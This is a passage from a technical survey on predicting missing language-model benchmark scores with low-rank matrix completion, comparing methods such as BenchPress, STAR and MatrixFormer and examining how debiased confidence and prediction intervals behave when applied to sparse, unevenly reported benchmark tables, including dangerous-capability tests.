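The second range is also lopsided, with its centre of 95.3% sitting 2.8 points above the bottom and 1.8 points below the top. An interval computed on the logit scale has to be converted back to percentages before anyone compares it with a percentage threshold.

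The transform also magnifies the noise in scores near 0% or 100%. On a benchmark with 100 independent questions, the standard error in logits is 0.2 at a score of 50% and 0.46 at 95%. BenchPress and the estimators above nevertheless give both scores equal weight. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite logits, so they have to be moved slightly inwards first, and how far can matter. Recording a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% raises its logit by 2.3, as much as the difference between 50% and 91%.

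### Accuracy on held-out scores

BenchPress makes its predictions in four steps:

1. Convert percentage scores to logits. Ratings such as Codeforces, a competitive programming scale, stay as they are.
2. Standardise each benchmark, so that its observed scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Fit Bias ALS with two factors and λ = 0.1, and average the results from ten random starting points, because ALS can settle on different answers from different starts.
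4. Reverse the first two steps to get back to ordinary scores.

To test it, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and the rest of the table. They repeated this with different random splits, for about 20,000 predictions in all. The median absolute error was 4.63 points. Guessing each benchmark's average, computed in logits, gave a median error of 10.04 points.

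They put 12 methods through the same test, each with seven ways of transforming the scores. These are the results with logits, as median percentage errors:

| Method | What it predicts from | Median error | Hidden scores predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-model regression | correlated models | 7.75% | 72% |
| Bias ALS (BenchPress) | offsets and two factors | 7.77% | 100% |
| Per-benchmark regression | correlated benchmarks | 7.95% | 79% |
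| Soft-Impute | two factors | 8.49% | 100% |
| Nearest models | average of similar models | 9.40% | 100% |
| Small neural network | the model's other scores | 9.65% | 100% |
| Non-negative factorisation | one non-negative factor | 10.12% | 100% |
| Nuclear norm | penalised singular values | 10.97% | 100% |
| Nearest benchmarks | average of similar benchmarks | 11.15% | 100% |
| Model average | the model's offset alone | 11.83% | 100% |
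| Probabilistic factorisation | three factors, no offsets | 13.07% | 100% |
| Benchmark average | the benchmark's average alone | 15.56% | 100% |

The two regression methods are about as accurate as Bias ALS, but they leave more than a fifth of the hidden scores blank. The blank cells are the ones with the least evidence, so a developer who wants a prediction for a rarely used test may not get one.

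Offsets account for much of BenchPress's accuracy. Using the model's average alone reduces the error from 15.56% to 11.83%, nearly half of the total improvement, and the two factors provide the rest. Probabilistic factorisation, which minimises the same kind of penalised error as Bias ALS but has no offsets, did worse than the model's average.

The nuclear-norm result needs more caution, because the λ of 5 was the largest value Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried and a larger one might have done better. Their version also had no offsets, so the penalty shrank general ability along with everything else. The result is consistent with the two standard estimators being nearly equal when both use the same λ and neither has offsets.

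Nearest-neighbour methods, which fill gaps by copying from similar rows or columns, may have an advantage when the gaps are not random. Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025) argue in *N²-Bench* that Soft-Impute fails when the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself. But in their tests on step counts and film ratings, Soft-Impute did about as well as most of the nearest-neighbour methods, and it beats both nearest-neighbour methods in the table above.

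BenchPress also works on other collections of scores. On a table from HELM, a public leaderboard, its median error was 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for guessing each benchmark's median. On Every Eval Ever, a community database of results, the two errors were 2.89 and 7.00. Guessing the median was already fairly accurate on HELM, and BenchPress improved on it by only 30%, so the smaller errors on these tables do not mean that they suit the method better.

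If the errors were normally distributed, a median error of 4.6 points would mean that one in ten was larger than 11.3 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that the real distribution has heavier tails, and that the typical error for the hardest model to predict is about 40 times that for the easiest.

### What a language model adds

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores. For each score, the prompt gave the known scores of the model being predicted and the results of the five most similar models that had been tested on the benchmark. With real model and benchmark names, GPT-5.5's median error was 3.50 points, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress. When labels such as "Benchmark A" replaced the names, GPT-5.5's error rose to 4.70.

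The names may have let GPT-5.5 use general knowledge about what a benchmark measures, or recall published scores. Published scores would not exist for an unreleased model or a private test, so the 3.50 is probably too optimistic for the developer's problem. Without names, GPT-5.5, BenchPress and the regression methods all had median errors of around 4.7 points. Such different methods may have similar errors because they are close to the limit of what the numbers in this table can predict, given how much the choice of harness can change a score.

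### STAR: adding written information

*STAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a factor model with written descriptions of each model and benchmark. The system collects the descriptions from technical reports, model cards and the web, filters out any scores, converts the text to numbers and adds these to a probabilistic factorisation. GPT-5.1 then compares the prediction with the scores of related and similar models and proposes an adjustment, which the system scales by a confidence rating.

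The test covered 285 models and 28 benchmarks that combine images and text. Hiding 95% of the scores for the 91 newest models left an average of 1.4 per model. The mean absolute error was 8.18 points for an existing probabilistic factorisation, 6.47 with the descriptions added and 5.69 for the full system.

Nearly half of that improvement came from a better statistical baseline rather than from the written information. On the average of two error measures, the existing factorisation scored 10.50 and STAR scored 7.22, but Wang and colleagues' own factorisation scored 9.00 without any descriptions. STAR's lead also narrowed as more scores became available. Neither factorisation had separate offsets, so the comparison doesn't measure how much STAR would gain over Bias ALS.

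STAR's clearest advantage is on a benchmark that no model in the table has taken. A low-rank fit has no data to set that benchmark's weights, so the penalty pulls them to zero. When Wang and colleagues hid all the scores for mathematics, reading text in images or Chinese-language tasks, the factorisation's error averaged 44 points and STAR's averaged 17. Some of STAR's advantage could come from memory, since GPT-5.1 may have seen older models' scores during training. A private test of dangerous skills would be a similar case, but an error of 17 points is too large to justify skipping the test.

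### MatrixFormer: a pretrained network for filling tables

MatrixFormer, from *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, is a neural network that replaces the fitting step. It was trained on more than a million artificial tables with different factor structures and patterns of gaps. It fills every missing cell of a new table in a single pass, with no λ or rank to choose.

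For benchmark scores, the paper compares it with kernel ridge, a method that predicts from the correlations between benchmarks. Each new model revealed its available scores on 15 chosen benchmarks, and the errors are in standard deviations:

| Table | MatrixFormer | Kernel ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Early BenchPress table, 83 models | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards, 118 models | 0.608 | 0.717 |
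| Text-embedding models, 263 models | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 0.290 | 0.271 |

MatrixFormer was more accurate than kernel ridge on the two sparse tables, about equal on the third and slightly worse on the last, which has no gaps. The first row is the closest to the developer's problem. Kernel ridge was about as inaccurate there as guessing each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer clearly beat guessing, but its error was still nine tenths of a standard deviation.

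The paper compares MatrixFormer with low-rank fits only on other kinds of data, not on benchmark scores. On 12 standard datasets, MatrixFormer's error was almost the same as Soft-Impute's when values were missing at random (0.689 against 0.694) but much lower when a value's chance of being missing depended on the value itself (1.536 against 2.187). On film ratings from Netflix, a factorisation with offsets, similar to Bias ALS, was slightly better than MatrixFormer. MatrixFormer also gives a full probability distribution for each missing score, which could supply a prediction interval directly, but the paper leaves testing those distributions to future work.

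## Correcting the bias and computing an interval

Chen and colleagues correct the fitted table for the penalty, which shrinks each factor by about λ/*p*. They also prove that the remaining errors are close to normally distributed, which makes it possible to compute a confidence interval for every missing score. The method has four steps:

1. Fit the table with one of the two standard estimators.
2. In every observed cell, take the residual (the observed score minus the fitted one), divide it by *p* and add it to the fitted score. Leave the missing cells alone.
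3. Keep only the *r* largest factors of the resulting table.
4. Estimate the variance of each entry and put an interval around it.

### Adding the residuals back

Steps 2 and 3 together give the debiased estimate

*M*<sup>d</sup> = best rank-*r* approximation to [*Z* + (1/*p*) *P*(*M* − *Z*)]

where *Z* is the fitted table, *M* holds the observed scores, and *P* puts a zero in every missing cell.

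In the last section's example, a quarter of the cells had scores, and the fit placed a model 12 points above average when it was actually 15 above. Suppose both figures hold on every benchmark and there is no noise. The residual in each observed cell is 3 points, and dividing it by 0.25 gives 12, so the observed cells rise from 12 to 24. The missing cells stay at 12. There are three missing cells for every observed one, so the row's average is now (24 + 3 × 12)/4 = 15, the true value.

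No single cell is correct yet, and step 2 also divides the noise by *p*, so a 5-point error in an observed score becomes a 20-point error. Step 3 deals with both problems. A few factors cannot reproduce an irregular mix of 24s and 12s, so the fitted values end up near the average of 15, and most of the noise cancels out across the row and column. Step 3 also extends the correction to the missing cells, which step 2 did not change.

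### Adding λ/*p* to the singular values

Chen and colleagues show that adding λ/*p* to each fitted singular value, without using the residuals, gives almost the same result. In the example, λ is 1 and *p* is 0.25, so the correction adds 4 to each value. This reverses the penalty's shrinkage, returning the first singular value from 16 to 20 and the second from 1 to 5.

The two corrections agree because the fit leaves λ units of each factor in the residuals, and dividing the residuals by *p* recovers the missing λ/*p*.

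This version shows that the correction changes only the sizes of the factors and keeps the fitted pattern of levels and weights. If noise has given a benchmark the wrong weights, the correction doesn't fix them. BenchPress shrinks its factors very little, so the correction would barely change its predictions. The theory could be useful there mainly for computing the interval.

### The variance of one entry

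A predicted score multiplies the model's levels by the benchmark's weights, and both are estimates. To a first approximation, the error in the prediction is

(error in levels) × (weights) + (levels) × (error in weights)

The approximation drops the product of the two errors, which is small if both errors are small. The two remaining parts are nearly independent, so their variances add up:

*v*<sub>ij</sub> = (σ²/*p*)(‖*V*<sub>j</sub>‖² + ‖*U*<sub>i</sub>‖²)

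Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. The table's singular vectors are the factors' levels and weights, rescaled so that the squares for each factor add up to one. *U*<sub>i</sub> is the model's row in these vectors, and *V*<sub>j</sub> is the benchmark's row.

The first term measures uncertainty about the model. It contains the *benchmark's* row because an error in a model's level matters more on a benchmark with a large weight. The second term measures uncertainty about the benchmark. It contains the model's row because an error in the weights matters more for a model with extreme levels, so the formula gives such models wider intervals.

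If the factors are spread evenly over *m* models and *n* benchmarks, ‖*U*<sub>i</sub>‖² is *r*/*m* and ‖*V*<sub>j</sub>‖² is *r*/*n*. The variance is then

σ²*r*/(scores per model) + σ²*r*/(scores per benchmark)

Each term is the usual result for a regression that estimates *r* numbers from that many noisy scores. The 95% confidence interval is *M*<sup>d</sup><sub>ij</sub> ± 1.96√*v*<sub>ij</sub>, using the debiased estimates in place of the unknown singular vectors.

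### An interval for a benchmark table

A table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that is 23.3% filled, like Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, has about 31 scores per model and about 20 per benchmark. If the table has exactly two evenly spread factors and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance is 1.6 for the model plus 2.6 for the benchmark, or 4.2. The standard error is then about 2.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval is ± 4.0 points.

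That interval is for the low-rank value, not the result of a future test. A new test adds noise with a variance of 25, so the combined standard error is √(4.2 + 25) = 5.4 and the 95% prediction interval is ± 10.6. If the safety threshold is 60, the whole prediction interval lies below it only when the predicted score is under 49.4. Collecting more scores for the table would narrow this interval very little, because test noise alone accounts for ± 9.8.

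The σ of 5 is an assumption. It is about right for a benchmark of 100 independent questions at a score of 50%, but the width of both intervals is proportional to it, so a σ of 8 would widen them to ± 6.4 and ± 16.9. A σ of 5 is probably too low. With half the scores hidden, it implies a median error of about 3.9 points, but BenchPress's was 4.63. A σ of about 6 would match that median but not the heavy tails.

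The formula also uses one value of *p* for the whole table. Replacing it with the number of scores that a particular model or benchmark really has gives a better idea of the width for that entry:

| Case (σ = 5, two factors) | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model and benchmark | 2.0 | ± 4.0 | ± 10.6 |
| Exceptional model, with ‖*U*<sub>i</sub>‖² three times the average | 3.0 | ± 6.0 | ± 11.5 |
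| New model with five scores | 3.5 | ± 6.9 | ± 12.0 |
| New model with five scores, benchmark with eight | 4.0 | ± 7.9 | ± 12.6 |

The last two rows are closest to the case of a developer who has run five benchmarks and wants to skip a sixth. They assume that the five are as informative as the average benchmark. If all five measured mainly general ability, they would provide little information about the model's level on the second factor, and the interval would have to be wider.

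The formula leaves out the offset that BenchPress estimates for each model and each benchmark. Counting this offset as a third number to estimate in each row and column widens the typical confidence interval from ± 4.0 to about ± 4.9.

### What Chen and colleagues prove

The main theorem splits the error in each entry into two parts:

*M*<sup>d</sup><sub>ij</sub> − *M\**<sub>ij</sub> = *g*<sub>ij</sub> + Δ<sub>ij</sub>

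The first part, *g*<sub>ij</sub>, is normally distributed with mean zero and the variance given above. The second part is a remainder that becomes negligible relative to the first as the table grows. The interval's coverage therefore approaches its stated level, such as 90% or 95%.

The proof assumes that the true table has rank exactly *r*, that every cell has the same independent chance *p* of being observed, and that the noise is independent and normal with the same σ everywhere. It is written for a square *n* by *n* table, though Chen and colleagues say that most of the results extend directly to rectangular ones. There are three further conditions:

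- **Enough scores.** The number of scores per row, *np*, must be at least of the order of κ⁸μ³*r*³log³*n*. Here κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one, and μ measures how unevenly the factors are spread over rows and columns.
- **Strong enough factors.** The smallest factor's singular value must be at least of the order of σ√(κ⁸μ*rn*log²*n*/*p*). Every real factor therefore has to stand well clear of the factors that noise creates.
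- **An entry that depends on the factors.** ‖*U*<sub>i</sub>‖ and ‖*V*<sub>j</sub>‖ must not both be close to zero. If they are, the two main parts of the error vanish and the neglected product of errors takes over, which is not normally distributed. Chen and colleagues note that it is hard to tell from the data whether an entry has this problem.

The eighth power of κ makes the requirement severe. If the first factor is three times as large as the last, κ⁸ is 6,561. Chen and colleagues expect that a better proof could weaken this requirement. The conditions also contain unspecified constants, so we cannot use them to confirm that any particular table is large enough.

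### Why the interval is hard to shorten

Chen and colleagues compare their debiased estimate with what an analyst could achieve knowing the exact levels of every other model and the exact weights of every other benchmark. The analyst would then need to estimate only the levels of model *i* and the weights of benchmark *j*. Even so, no unbiased estimator could have a variance noticeably below *v*<sub>ij</sub>, a limit known as the Cramér–Rao bound. In large tables, the debiased estimate's variance comes arbitrarily close to this bound without the extra information.

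An estimator with some shrinkage can have a smaller typical error than an unbiased one, particularly when there are few scores. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the debiased estimate was more accurate than the shrunken one at every noise level they tried, but the simulated tables had far more data in each row than a benchmark table has.

### Coverage in simulations

Chen and colleagues simulated eight settings in all, each with 200 repetitions on the 1,000-by-1,000 tables described in the first section. The 95% intervals had this average coverage:

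| Rank | Cells observed | Lower noise | Higher noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 40% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 20% | 92.3% | 92.7% |

These are good results, since the higher noise was about half the size of a typical entry. Coverage was always slightly below 95%, though, and fell as the rank rose or the table got sparser. Noise hardly affected coverage, because the formula widens the interval when σ is larger.

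Even the hardest simulated setting was easier than a benchmark table. It had 200 observed scores in each row and about 20 for each parameter of a rank-five table. The 84-by-133 table has 31 observed scores in an average row and about six per parameter, assuming rank two. The simulated factors were also equally strong (κ = 1), whereas general ability dominates benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues also gave the formula the true σ, which nobody knows for real scores. Coverage was clearly lower on real temperature records.

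### Splitting the scores into two halves

Chen and colleagues use the same scores to fit the table and to correct it. The fit has adapted to those scores, so the residuals are not an independent sample of its errors. They devote much of their proof to showing that this dependence is too weak to matter in a large table.

Xia and Yuan (2019), in *Statistical Inferences of Linear Forms for Noisy Matrix Completion*, avoid the dependence by splitting the scores at random into two halves:

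1. Fit one table to each half.
2. Correct the first table with the residuals from the second half of the scores, and the second table with the residuals from the first half. Divide each residual by the share of all cells that its half contains.
3. Project each corrected table onto its *r* largest factors.
4. Average the two tables.

Each correction now uses scores left out of the fit, so it is unbiased whatever method produced the fit. The first step can use any estimator whose largest error over the whole table is small compared with the noise. Averaging the two tables keeps every score in the final estimate, and the variance formula is the same as Chen and colleagues'. The proof also covers rectangular tables and non-normal noise, as long as extreme errors are rare enough.

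The split also supplies an estimate of σ. Xia and Yuan fit a table to each half of the scores and average the squared residuals of the other half from that table. On benchmark data, this estimate would include errors from omitted factors and different harnesses along with test noise. Including those errors would widen the intervals, which is better than ignoring them, but the estimate would spread the errors evenly over all the cells when they may be concentrated in a few.

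Xia and Yuan's intervals also cover sums and differences of entries. For example, a developer may want to know whether a new model would beat its predecessor on a test that neither has taken. The variance of the predicted difference between models *i* and *k* on benchmark *j* is

(σ²/*p*)(‖*U*<sub>i</sub> − *U*<sub>k</sub>‖² + 2‖*V*<sub>j</sub>‖²)

An error in the benchmark's weights moves both models' predictions. If the models have similar levels, it moves both predictions by the same amount and cancels out of the difference. In the 84-by-133 example, the 95% interval for the difference is then about ± 3.5 points. Treating the two predictions as independent would give ± 5.7.

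To test the theory, Xia and Yuan simulated 2,000 by 2,000 tables with three factors and about 14 to 17% of the entries observed. Over 1,000 runs, the errors in single entries, differences and longer sums all closely followed a normal distribution, whether the noise was normal or uniform.

On real film ratings from MovieLens, however, Xia and Yuan found that the correction worked better when they added the residuals *without* scaling them up. They suggest this may be because some users rate many more films than others, or because the distribution of the noise is unknown. Dividing by a single *p* makes the correction too large for rows with many scores and too small for rows with few. Models also differ widely in how many scores they have, so the standard correction could cause the same problem in a benchmark table.

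Splitting the data is a problem when scores are scarce. Half of the observed scores in the 84-by-133 table is 1,302, about three for each of the 430 numbers needed to specify a rank-two table. A benchmark with eight scores would have about four in each half to estimate two weights and perhaps an offset. In a very large table, the two halves together may give the same precision as the full data, but here either starting fit could be poor.

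### Intervals for other kinds of data

The correction can account for some cells being more likely to be observed than others if the analyst knows the probabilities. *Statistical Inference for Matching Decisions via Matrix Completion under Dependent Missingness* (2025) applies the split-sample method to the rewards from assigning tasks to people. Which cells have data depends on how the tasks were matched to people, so the method divides each residual by the probability of observing its cell under the matching rule. Developers don't follow such a rule when choosing which benchmark scores to publish.

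A newer method, described by Huang and Gu (2026) in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, needs no separate correction. It works with tables of individual answers, such as whether each language model got each question right, and assumes that a low-rank table determines the log-odds of a correct answer. The method finds a good starting point and improves it by ordinary gradient descent, with no explicit penalty. Huang and Gu prove that the errors in the result are approximately normal, so the analyst can compute intervals from it directly. The method can also produce a band that covers many missing entries at once.

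For right-or-wrong answers, this removes the need to assume a σ. If the chance of a correct answer is *q*, the variance of that answer is *q*(1 − *q*), so the model determines the noise. Huang and Gu use the method to rank language models' abilities with a measure of uncertainty. But the analyst needs answers to individual questions, which developers' announcements rarely include, and the theory still assumes that every answer is equally likely to be missing.

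### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible low-rank tables, and updates it with the observed scores. The analyst then draws many complete tables from the updated distribution. A cell's 95% credible interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of its values across those tables. The method does not require a large table, but in a small one the interval can depend heavily on the prior.

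Yuchi, Mak and Xie (2021), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, argue that Bayesian intervals are most useful when data are scarce, because Chen and colleagues' theory requires a minimum number of observations. They also tested intervals that ignore error in the estimated factors. They simulated 8-by-8 tables of rank two, observed 36 of the 64 entries with noise, and computed 95% intervals that treated the estimated factors as exact. Over 50 repetitions, these intervals contained only 46.1% of the true values.

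This result is a reason not to take the benchmark weights from a published fit, estimate a new model's levels from five scores and report the ordinary regression interval. That interval would leave out the uncertainty about the weights. The test did not cover Chen and colleagues' formula, which includes errors in both the levels and the weights. Yuchi and colleagues' own method also includes the uncertainty about the weights, because it draws many plausible sets of factors.

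Mai (2021), in *Numerical comparisons between Bayesian and frequentist low-rank matrix completion*, compared the debiased estimator directly with Bayesian ones. The artificial tables had 100 rows and 100 or 1,000 columns, and the noise had a variance of 1. These are the mean squared errors for the 100-by-100 tables, averaged over 50 runs, beside the average variance that Chen and colleagues' formula implies:

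| Rank | Cells missing | Formula | Debiased | Bayesian, rank known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.200 | 0.545 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.200 | 0.233 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.500 | 3.755 | 1.083 |

With half or more of the cells observed, the formula was accurate and the two methods were equally good. With 80% missing, the debiased estimator's error was 2.7 times what the formula implies at rank two and 7.5 times at rank five. The 84-by-133 table is about the same size and 77% empty, so the row for rank two and 80% missing is the closest match. If errors on the 84-by-133 table exceeded the formula to the same degree, their typical size would be 3.4 points instead of 2.0.

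The debiased error varied widely between runs. At rank two with 80% of the entries missing, its standard deviation across runs was 0.805, larger than its average, so a few very bad fits probably account for much of the excess. An analyst with one real table cannot tell whether its fit is one of the bad ones.

The error may come more from the starting fit than from the debiasing. Mai suggests that alternating least squares, the method used for the starting fit, is unstable when data are scarce. In the same setting, the error on the missing cells was 0.618 both before and after debiasing, so there was apparently little shrinkage to correct. A stronger penalty might have made the starting estimates more stable. Larger tables also helped. With 1,000 columns, rank two and 80% of cells missing, the debiased error was 0.133 and the Bayesian error was 0.134.

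Mai also found that the debiased intervals were much shorter than the Bayesian ones. In the 100-by-100 tables with rank two and 80% missing, the 95% debiased interval had an average length of 1.27, compared with 3.42 for an 89% credible interval. But much of this gap seems to come from an error in Mai's variance formula, which omits division by the share of cells observed. Restoring that division would lengthen the debiased interval to 2.84. The Bayesian method also deliberately gives the data less than full weight, which widens its intervals.

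Mai reports that the short intervals always contained the true values, and therefore gives no coverage rates. This is hard to reconcile with the errors in a second set of simulations, which added 50 weak factors to a rank-two table. With 20% of the cells missing, the debiased interval extended 0.27 on either side of the estimate and the Bayesian one 0.35, while the typical error of both methods was 0.74. Nearly all of that error came from the weak factors that the fit left out, and neither interval was wide enough to allow for it.

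## Checking the assumptions against benchmark data

Chen and colleagues prove that their intervals are accurate for a large table with exactly *r* factors, randomly scattered gaps, and independent noise of the same size in every cell. A table of benchmark scores has none of these properties. Most of these differences make the intervals too narrow, and some also shift them away from the true value.

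### Exact low rank

Chen and colleagues tested their method on the daily temperatures that 1,400 weather stations recorded in 2018. The table is nearly low-rank. They hid part of it at random and computed 95% intervals for all the entries, with these averages over 20 repetitions:

| Entries observed | Coverage | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.7% | 3.67 |
| 60% | 82.7% | 2.88 |
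| 70% | 84.3% | 2.34 |
| 80% | 87.3% | 2.02 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 1.83 |

With half the entries observed, the intervals missed more than three times as often as they should have. If the errors were roughly normal, the intervals needed to be 44% wider, which means the actual error variance was about twice what the formula gave. Chen and colleagues suggest two causes: the true temperatures may be only approximately low-rank, and the noise may not be independent. The pattern of missing entries cannot be the cause, because it was random.

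Coverage may look better with 90% of the table observed partly because the averages include the observed entries, which the method had already used in the fit. Coverage of the hidden entries alone could have been lower.

In *Inference for Low-Rank Models*, Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2021) extend the theory to tables that are only approximately low-rank, provided the part that the factors leave out shrinks towards zero in every cell as the table grows. They also prove that no method can guarantee accurate estimates of single entries unless the factors are strong and spread over many rows and columns. Averages over many entries need weaker conditions, so an interval for a model's average score on 50 benchmarks may be reliable even when the interval for its score on one of them is not.

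### A skill that no factor carries

Suppose the safety threshold is 60 and a model's cyberattack score would be 49 based on two factors alone. Specialised training adds 12 points on this benchmark and nothing elsewhere, so the true score is 61. The rest of the table is the same as in the last section's 84-by-133 illustration, with noise of 5 points.

If the fit recovers the two factors well, the 95% confidence interval is about 45 to 53 and the 95% prediction interval is about 38 to 59.6. Both intervals are entirely below the threshold, but the test score would be 60 or more about 58% of the time. Over many repetitions, the confidence interval would almost never contain 61, and the prediction interval would contain the test score only about 40% of the time.

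Debiasing cannot restore the 12 points. It adds back residuals from observed cells, and this model's cyberattack cell is empty.

Scores from other models with the same skill would hardly help. Even if half of the 84 models had it, the skill would put that half 6 points above the benchmark's average and the other half 6 points below. This pattern is a factor with a singular value of 6√84 ≈ 55. Noise alone can produce singular values of about 214 in this table, so a two-factor fit would discard the skill along with the noise. A skill of this size would have to affect about 16 benchmarks to match the largest noise factors.

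According to *Inference for Low-rank Models without Estimating the Rank* (2023), when extra factors are fitted as a precaution, the usual debiasing keeps some that noise created, which adds a new shrinkage-like bias. The paper proposes a procedure that still works when the chosen rank is too high. This would help an analyst who cannot decide between two factors and four, but no choice of rank can recover a skill that appears only in the missing cell.

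Another option is to set the interval width from the fit's errors on known entries. In the simulations of *Conformalized Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2026), when too few factors were fitted, the estimated noise included the leftover structure, so the intervals widened. A formula with an assumed σ would not have widened them. But one model's unusual skill adds very little to errors pooled over thousands of cells, so the intervals would widen much less than they should for that model.

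### Uneven gaps

Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the gaps in their table are not evenly scattered, because popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented.

One effect is on the width. In the illustration, the 95% confidence interval is ± 4.0 for an average model, which has about 31 scores. For a new model with five scores, on a benchmark with the average 19.6, the variance is

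25 × 2/5 + 25 × 2/19.6 = 10 + 2.6 = 12.6

which gives ± 6.9. An analyst who used the table's overall fill rate would still report ± 4.0, and that "95%" interval would cover the low-rank value only about 74% of the time.

Counting the model's own scores is consistent with Chen and colleagues' theory. Their lower bound on the variance, before they simplify it, is a sum over the benchmarks the model has taken, so it depends on both how many there are and which ones.

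For example, suppose every benchmark has a weight of 1 on general ability. On the second factor, coding tests have a weight of +1, while competition mathematics and the cyberattack test have −1. A developer has run four coding tests and one mathematics test. The coding scores measure the sum of the model's two levels, but the cyberattack score depends on the difference between them, which only the mathematics score measures. The prediction therefore depends entirely on one noisy score. The model's part of the variance is 25 instead of 10, and the interval widens to ± 10.3. Replacing two of the coding tests with mathematics tests would narrow it to about ± 6.5.

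### Selective reporting

Developers also choose which results to publish, and this can shift the centre of the interval. Suppose a developer publishes a score only if it is above the model's true level on that test. With normal noise of 5 points, the published scores are 4 points too high on average. If the developer does this on every test, the model's offset is 4 points too high, and so are the predictions for its missing scores. The ± 4.0 interval would then cover the low-rank value only about half the time. Collecting more scores selected this way would reduce coverage further, because the interval would narrow around the wrong value.

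For an ordinary benchmark, hiding weak results makes predictions too high, which is the safer error when judging whether a model is dangerous. But developers may prefer to hide *high* scores on a cyberattack test. If they all published only results that fell below the true level, the benchmark's average would be 4 points too low, and so would the prediction for a new model.

Reporting that depends only on the fitted factors does less harm. If strong models simply have more reported scores, the noise in those scores still averages zero, and a regression on them is centred correctly. The regression's centre shifts when reporting depends on something the factors leave out, such as a lucky run or an unusual skill.

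The standard fix is to weight each score by the inverse of its probability of appearing in the table. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* that this is unstable when few entries are observed, and sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. For example, a score with an estimated 2% chance of appearing gets a weight of 50, but if the true chance is 4%, the weight should be 25. If developers never publish their scores on a test, those scores have zero probability of appearing, and no weight can make up for their absence.

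Their alternative fits two low-rank tables together, one for the values and one for the log-odds that each value is observed. The two tables can share some factors and not others. For example, people's taste affects both whether they rate a film and how highly, while the film's availability on a streaming service affects only whether they rate it. The method predicted missing entries substantially better than competing methods, but its theory covers only the accuracy of the estimates and does not provide intervals.

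**Using a complete block around the missing score.** Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, do construct intervals, and they don't need to estimate any reporting probabilities. For a missing score of model C on a cyberattack test, the method works as follows:

1. Find other models that have taken the cyberattack test, and benchmarks that C has taken, such that all of these models have taken all of these benchmarks.
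2. Reduce this complete block to its largest few factors, to remove noise.
3. Find the weighted combination of the other models that best reproduces C's scores on those benchmarks.
4. Apply the same weights to the other models' cyberattack scores.

Which scores are missing can depend on the underlying factors in any way, and some scores may have no chance of being observed. But the noise must average zero given the factors and the pattern of missing scores, so the assumption fails if only lucky results are published. Agarwal and colleagues call this assumption "fundamentally untestable".

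In their simulations, 90% intervals had close to 90% coverage on tables from 25 by 25 to 500 by 500. These tables were easy because only one entry was missing and the method was given the true rank. Even the smallest table had 24 other rows and 24 other columns to predict from. A developer with five scores has at most five columns, and the largest complete blocks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos list are similarly small (for example, 11 models on seven benchmarks). The simulations also used only 100 repetitions per setting, which is too few to distinguish 90% coverage from 87%.

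**Using a regular pattern of gaps.** The gaps in economists' tables often form blocks, because a policy starts at a known date and stays in force. *Matrix Completion When Missing Is Not at Random* (2023) divides the missing entries into groups and fits a separate part of the table for each, which makes intervals for group averages possible. *Entrywise Inference for Missing Panel Data* (2024) provides intervals for single entries in such tables. Benchmark tables have some of this structure, since developers rarely run old models on new tests, but the blocks are irregular because developers also skip tests for other reasons.

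### Unequal noise

On the logit scale, a score of 95% on 100 questions is about 2.3 times as noisy as a score of 50%, but the interval formula uses a single σ for both. If half the cells in a table have scores near 95% and half have scores near 50%, the pooled σ is 0.35, while the true values are 0.46 and 0.20. Ignoring error in the low-rank value, 95% prediction intervals with this σ would cover 87% of the results near 95% and 99.9% of those near 50%. The average would be about 93%, so the problem would be hard to see in a check of overall coverage. The strongest models would get the intervals that are too narrow, because they have the most scores near the top. Without the logit transform, the pattern reverses, because the standard error is 2.2 points at 95% and 5 points at 50%.

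This is one of the easier problems to fix because the number of questions is usually public. An analyst can calculate each cell's test noise, give noisy scores less weight in the fit, and use the target benchmark's own noise in the prediction interval. For individual answers, Huang and Gu's method already allows for unequal noise.

Agarwal and colleagues instead estimate the noise variance in each cell from the data. They apply their method to the scores and again to the squared scores, then subtract the square of the first estimate from the second. Their guarantee for the resulting intervals requires bounded noise, which percentage scores satisfy. In a small table, however, the subtraction can be unreliable. If a score is 15 points above average and its noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected square is 225 + 25 = 250. A 10% error in estimating it would be 25, as large as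 the noise variance.

### Correlated noise

Averaging over many scores in the fit reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose each of a model's 31 scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the developer's test harness shifts all of them by a common amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. Treating all the error as independent would give the model's average a standard error of 1.05 points. The correct standard error is 3.1 points, and it would stay above 3 even with thousands of scores from the same harness.

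The effect of this shift depends on who runs the sixth test. If the developer uses the same harness, the shift will also appear in the new score, so the prediction should include it. If an outside evaluator uses a different harness, the prediction will be off by the difference between the two harnesses' effects on the score. It will be too low if the developer's harness produces lower scores than the evaluator's.

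Related models, such as modified copies of one base model, cause a similar problem within a column. If a benchmark's 20 scores come from five families of four models, and errors within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the scores carry about as much information as eight independent ones. The ± 4.0 interval should then be about ± 5.5.

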